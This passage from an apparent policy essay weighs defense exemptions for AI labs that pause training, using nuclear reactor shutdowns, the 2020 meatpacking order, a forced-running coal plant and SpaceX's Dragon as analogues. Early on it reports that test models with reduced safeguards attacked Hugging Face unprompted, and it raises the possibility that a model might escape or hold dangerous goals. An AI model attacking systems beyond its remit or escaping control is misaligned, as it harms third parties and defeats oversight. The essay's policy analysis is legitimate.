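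Theft is different because the weights exist before any customer receives them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* counts harm from stolen models as misuse, alongside harm from models in use. A classified network may be very secure, but a thief could still try to steal the weights from the lab's own servers. Delivering a model to the government also creates a second copy to protect. If a lab had stopped training because its security was too weak, an exemption for defense work would let it train a more valuable model for thieves to target before it had fixed its security.

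The argument for an exemption is weakest when the lab fears that the model itself will misbehave. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's models had reduced safeguards for testing when they attacked Hugging Face, but nobody had instructed them to target that company. The harm happened before any customer was involved, so selling the finished model only to the Pentagon would not have prevented it.

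A defense agency could answer that it would also take over the training and run it in a secure government facility. This would help protect the model from theft and might make it harder for the model to escape, but it would not show whether the model had learned dangerous goals, and fewer outside researchers would be able to check.

### Emergencies and a narrow exemption

The best argument for an exemption is that nobody can foresee every emergency. For instance, an enemy might use AI to attack power grids when the only model that could find the weaknesses in time is one a lab has held back. Amodei compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to World War II Marines facing medieval swordsmen. A government that believed this would not accept a rule it could never suspend. In a crisis it might ignore the rule, perhaps in secret, whereas a written exemption would at least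 leave a record of who made the decision and why.

This justifies early access to a finished model much better than it justifies continued training. If an attack is days away, a model the lab has not yet trained will arrive too late. If the danger is years away, Congress has time to debate it. Some cases fall in between, such as a model that needs only a few more weeks of reinforcement learning. But the general rivalry with China will last for years, so if it were grounds for an exemption, the duty to pause would never apply.

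A narrow exemption would cover one named, finished model for use on a closed network against a specific threat. The president or a cabinet secretary would have to find in writing that existing models, including those of rival labs, could not do the job. The agency that wanted the model should not be able to approve its own request. The exemption could lift safeguards against public misuse, such as filters that block cyber work, but should keep the monitoring of the model's behavior and the protections against theft.

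The exemption should also expire after perhaps 90 days unless the official makes a finding based on new evidence. Independent evaluators with security clearances could examine the model before use, or within days if the emergency left no time beforehand. Congress should receive the full reasons, in a classified annex if necessary, and the public should at least learn that an exemption exists. The number of exemptions in force would also be worth publishing, since they can multiply quickly, as they have under the Clean Air Act.

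The written finding need not take long, and most of the other checks could follow once the model was in use. This speaks to the objection some officials would raise, that these conditions are too slow for a war. The government's conflict of interest is harder to fix. Requiring approval from a court or congressional leaders after the first 90 days would reduce it, but would also cause some delay and increase the risk of leaks.

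## Safety shutdowns and forced operation in other industries

No frontier lab has yet stopped training for months while a military relied on its models, so evidence on long stops has to come from other industries. In the late 1980s, the US government shut down the reactors that supplied its nuclear weapons program because it doubted they were safe, and the reactors never made weapons material again. But more recently, it has urged meatpacking plants to stay open during a pandemic and ordered a coal plant to run past its closing date. These cases are too few to show how often dependence prevents a stop, but they suggest what makes a stop easier for a government to accept.

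### Reactors that supplied the nuclear arsenal

The N Reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium for nuclear weapons. Like the Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, it used graphite to moderate the nuclear reaction and had no containment building. The Department of Energy owned the reactor and paid a contractor to run it. In December 1986, the department announced that it would close the reactor for six months of safety work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl-Like Reactor in U.S. to Shut Down*. It had already closed Hanford's two plutonium processing plants in October over lapses in safeguards and security. Together, the reactor and the plants accounted for about 20% of US plutonium production.

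Two of the six outside experts who reviewed the reactor wanted the department to close it permanently in the near future. Joseph Salgado, the department's under secretary, replied that "national security reasons do not allow the permanent shutdown of the N-reactor". But the Pentagon agreed it could manage without the reactor for six months. Officials might likewise tolerate a short training halt but rule out an open-ended one.

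Salgado's position lasted about 14 months. By February 1988, contractors had nearly finished a $70 million overhaul of the N Reactor, but the department now preferred to mothball it and save $150 million in operating costs the next year. The reactor never restarted. The Los Angeles Times' *$70-Million Overhaul of Nuclear Reactor Nearly Done* reported that the government had substantial plutonium reserves and could also reuse plutonium from warheads it had to remove under a new treaty with the Soviet Union, or make more at its Savannah River site in South Carolina.

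Savannah River is a harder test because its three working reactors were the country's only source of tritium, a radioactive gas that warheads need. Tritium decays, so the military has to keep replacing it. None of the reactors was running after August 1988. At one of them, operators did not report a problem during a restart until the reactor shut itself down, and did not tell the Department of Energy about a small power increase until the next day. The department ordered that reactor to stay shut until the contractor addressed its concerns, according to *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-Reactor at Savannah River* (1988), by GAO, Congress's audit office.

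The closures raised fears of "unilateral disarmament" (Los Angeles Times, *Tritium Supply Called Enough for Defense Needs*), a phrase the Pentagon's top AI officer also used in September 2026 about slowing down AI. Some officials warned that tritium could run short by the summer of 1989 and that the military might have to take it from some weapons to keep others working. Troy Wade, a senior Energy Department official, then told senators that the need to restart was "becoming critical" but that supplies would last at least until the end of 1989 (Los Angeles Times, *Official Calls Tritium Supply Stretchable*). The United States ended up making no tritium for the rest of the century (GAO, 2000).

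That was possible because the government was retiring weapons quickly enough to live within a shrinking supply of tritium. Tritium decays by about 5% a year, so a stock that can supply *N* weapons today can supply *N* × 0.95^*t* weapons after *t* years. Suppose that in 1988 the country had just enough for its roughly 22,000 weapons, and that each weapon needed the same amount. Without new production, that stock could have supplied about 17,000 weapons in 1993 and 9,200 in 2005. By the late 1990s, officials did not expect to need new tritium until 2005, or 2011 if a further arms treaty took effect, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

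The Energy Department expected the need to continue and kept trying to restart one of the reactors, the K reactor. In December 1991, Energy Secretary James Watkins cleared it to prepare for production. By then the shutdown had lasted more than three years, and the work had cost nearly $1 billion (Los Angeles Times, *Savannah Nuclear Site Cleared to Resume Production*, 1991). GAO had meanwhile advised in *Nuclear material* that falling demand left more time to settle safety questions. In March 1993, Watkins's successor, Hazel O'Leary, gave up on restarting the reactor. Repairs and modernization had cost about $1.5 billion in total (Lippman, *Savannah River Reactor to Stay Shut; 1,200 Layoffs Set*, 1993).

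Workers at Rocky Flats, near Denver, shaped plutonium into warhead cores. FBI agents raided the plant in June 1989 to look for evidence of environmental crimes, and the Energy Department suspended plutonium work that November. The department planned to resume it, but in January 1992 President George H. W. Bush canceled further production of the W88, the warhead the plant had been making cores for. This is the nuclear case most like a pause in AI training, because the military still had its working weapons and lost only new ones.

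These shutdowns are evidence against the claim that a government will never accept a long safety stop in something its military needs. Savannah River is the strongest example because officials thought the shortage was real and still kept the reactors closed. But they were lucky that the Cold War was about to end, which nobody could have known in 1988. If it had continued, the department might have restarted the K reactor sooner or accepted more risk.

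The government also made these decisions about its own plants. At Savannah River, it stepped in as the customer after the contractor's operators failed to report problems promptly. A lab that pauses, by contrast, would be a private supplier stopping on its own judgment. Officials may trust their own engineers more than a company whose motives they suspect.

The Energy Department was not especially cautious either. It rejected permanent independent oversight of its reactors, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not monitor, and it planned to restart the N Reactor before finishing the safeguards against a hydrogen explosion. The N Reactor had suffered from equipment failures and human error for years before Chernobyl drew attention to it. Dependence on the reactor may have delayed its shutdown but did not prevent it.

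### The meatpacking order of 2020

In April 2020, COVID-19 outbreaks were closing American slaughterhouses. On April 28, President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act in an executive order on meat and poultry. The order was weaker than the headlines suggested. Newspapers had reported that Trump was forcing plants to stay open, according to Reason (2020), a libertarian magazine.

The executive order *Delegating Authority Under the Defense Production Act* (Federal Register, 2020) directed the agriculture secretary to take "all appropriate action" to keep processors running in line with federal health guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order on the Food Supply Chain and the Defense Production Act* (2020) concluded that the order did not itself require any plant to stay open. The secretary could have issued binding orders under it, but the day after it was signed,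 the Department of Agriculture said it would first work with the companies and with state and local officials.

Trump complained in the order that actions by some states had completely closed large plants, and Reason reported that officials took the order to mean states could no longer do so. The order therefore did more to weaken the authorities that wanted plants to stop than to compel unwilling suppliers to operate. A president could likewise help an AI lab that wanted to continue development get around a state regulator that wanted it to pause.

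The health guidance was also weak. Brookings' *The president can't force meat factories to open* points out that the guidance created no new legal duties, recommended many precautions only "if feasible", and allowed infected workers without symptoms to stay on the production line. The Labor Department said it would not enforce the remaining rules against companies that documented in good faith why they could not comply. An order to keep an AI model running "consistent with" safety guidance would offer little protection if the guidance were this loose.

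The order did not fully protect companies from lawsuits either. The Defense Production Act has a liability defense, but the Congressional Research Service notes that courts have not settled whether it covers injuries as well as broken contracts. A lab that obeyed an order to supply a dangerous model might therefore still have to pay people the model harmed.

Taylor, Boulos and Almond estimated in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2020 that livestock plants were associated with 236,000 to 310,000 COVID-19 cases and 4,300 to 5,200 deaths by July 21. Most of these cases and deaths probably resulted from spread in the surrounding communities. They also found evidence that closing a plant reduced cases in its county. Because their totals include infections from before the order, we can't tell from them how many the order caused. But the findings suggest that the closures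 it discouraged were saving lives.

Closing a meat plant reduces supply almost immediately, whereas the military keeps the model it already has if a lab stops training. Trump wrote in the order that closing one large beef plant could eliminate more than 10 million servings in a day.

### The coal plant that was due to close

The J.H. Campbell power plant in Michigan is the clearest recent case of the government preventing a shutdown. Its owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close it on May 31, 2025, under a plan that the state regulator and the regional grid operator had approved. Eight days earlier, the Energy Department ordered the plant to remain available. The order relied on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which authorizes temporary orders to generate electricity in an emergency.

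Michigan's attorney general argued that the department had never before delayed a plant's retirement unless the utility or a local government asked it to, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration leans on coal power plants to address rising energy demand*. The department has since issued similar orders for coal plants in Indiana, Colorado, Florida and Washington State.

The evidence of an emergency was weak and weakened further. The first order drew on an assessment that rated the region's risk of a power shortage as "elevated". By summer 2026, the same body had lowered the rating to "normal" without counting Campbell's electricity, as The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026) points out. In later orders, the department claimed the emergency was likely to last for years.

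On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit struck down the first order. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote for a unanimous panel that the emergency power is "essentially a narrow, last-resort backstop", according to ABC News' *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026). The "mere possibility" of a shortage was not enough, especially when the department had not specified how severe it might be or when it might happen. On October 26, the department asked for a rehearing, and 13 states supported it, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2025).

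The plant is still under federal orders. The department issued the seventh order on November 13, and it runs until February 12 (Planet Detroit, *Federal energy officials order Campbell coal plant to keep running through February*, 2026). Each order lasts 90 days, but the court took almost 16 months to rule on the first. A government can therefore lose in court and still get more than a year of forced operation. A 90-day limit on an AI exemption would do little if the official who wanted the exemption could keep renewing it.

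Consumers Energy says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). The cost to customers is less clear. At the court hearing, the company's lawyer put the net cost at $43 million, according to Canary Media, while the challengers' estimates were much higher. In court, the company mainly sought to protect its right to recover the extra cost from consumers. A supplier that expects someone else to pay has little reason to fight an order, so the government might find it easier to compel a lab if it offered to cover the lab's costs, though money would not resolve the lab's safety concerns.

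Consumers Energy was closing Campbell to save money, and the orders required it only to run a plant it already had. The orders are much more like an order against withdrawing an AI model than an order to train a new one. Section 202(c) covers only electricity, so the government could not use it on a model. A lab also could not count on judges in a defense case being as skeptical as the judges in the Campbell case. Two weeks after the Campbell ruling, other judges on the D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon in a case involving Anthropic.

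### Musk's threat to retire Dragon

On June 5, 2025, President Trump threatened to cut Elon Musk's government contracts, and Musk replied that SpaceX would "begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately". Dragon was the only American craft able to carry crews to and from the International Space Station, and the only alternative was Russia's Soyuz (Associated Press, *Musk backs off threat to decommission Dragon space capsule*, 2025). Musk withdrew the threat within hours, after another X user advised both men to cool off.

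The threat shows how officials react when an essential supplier talks about withdrawing, although it had nothing to do with safety. One NASA official called it "really terrifying" in The Washington Post's *NASA, Pentagon push for SpaceX alternatives amid Trump's feud with Musk*. Within days, officials had asked at least three rival companies when their rockets might be ready for government missions. Senator Warren asked the acting national security adviser for his contingency plans. Stone reported for Reuters that the administration was also looking for partners other than SpaceX on its Golden Dome missile defense system, a search that had begun before the quarrel.

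Trump did not carry out his threat either. A White House review found that most of SpaceX's contracts were too important to the Pentagon and NASA to cancel, according to Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025). The government's dependence on SpaceX protected the company, as it does in the bargaining model when a government has one supplier and little power to compel it. That protection may not last, because the dispute gave officials a reason to find other suppliers. The Pentagon reacted to Anthropic in much the same way in early 2026.

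Dragon also made a safety stop possible. Boeing's rival capsule, Starliner, had so many problems on its first crewed flight in 2024 that NASA decided it was too risky to bring the two astronauts home in it. They returned on a Dragon in March 2025, more than nine months after launch. Rejecting Starliner left NASA with no American alternative to Dragon when Musk made his threat. The Pentagon could have the same problem with AI suppliers. If one lab halts training, the Pentagon can turn to the others, but it then has more to lose if a second lab wants to stop.

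### What separates the cases

The table compares the cases with a training halt at a lab that supplies the Pentagon.

| Case | Reserve | Substitute | Who made the safety decision | What a stop would cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N Reactor | Large plutonium stocks | Savannah River; plutonium from old warheads | The Energy Department, which owned it | Material for future weapons |
| Savannah River | Tritium, shrinking by about 5% a year | Tritium from retired weapons | The Energy Department | Upkeep of existing weapons |
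| Rocky Flats | The existing arsenal | None for making new cores at scale | The Energy Department, after an FBI raid | New warheads |
| Meatpacking | Little fresh meat | Other plants and other food | Companies, states and federal agencies | Present supply |
| Campbell | Little stored electricity | Other power plants | No safety decision; the owner was closing it to save money | Present supply |
| Dragon | None | Soyuz | No safety decision | Present supply |
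| Training halt | The installed model | Rival labs' models | The lab | Future models |

Reserves help explain why the nuclear shutdowns could last. A lab's installed model is an even better reserve than tritium, because it does not decay and is not used up. But its military value can fall if an adversary's models improve. Arms control eased that problem for the nuclear arsenal, since the treaties limited both sides. The Pentagon would find a long halt by American labs much easier to accept if China's labs had stopped too.

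But the Campbell orders show that a government may force a supplier to continue even when substitutes are available. The court found no emergency, and the region's power outlook improved even without counting the plant. Officials can therefore claim to depend on a supplier when they mainly want it to continue for other reasons. A lab should expect similar treatment if a president sees any slowdown as a defeat, even if the Pentagon has other models to use.

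The Energy Department also had authority over safety, so it could close its reactors without having to convince a skeptical customer that a contractor was acting in good faith. A lab has to convince officials, and its case would be stronger if independent evaluators had confirmed the danger. Salgado's refusal to close the N Reactor permanently, against the advice of two of the department's own outside experts, shows why those evaluators should not answer to the agency that uses the model.

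In both cases where the federal government pushed for continued operation, it wanted existing facilities to keep supplying what they already made. It did not try to make a company develop something new. This fits the legal analysis of the Defense Production Act, and it suggests that a lab would be less likely to face compulsion for halting training than for withdrawing its existing models.

The longest nuclear shutdowns were also supposed to be shorter. The department announced a six-month shutdown of the N Reactor, and its restart dates for Savannah River kept slipping as repairs ran late. Nobody had to persuade the Pentagon in 1988 to go without tritium production for more than a decade. A lab might likewise find it easier to extend a short halt, one repair at a time, than to announce a year-long one. But if the lab had planned the longer halt all along, officials would have good reason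 to feel deceived.
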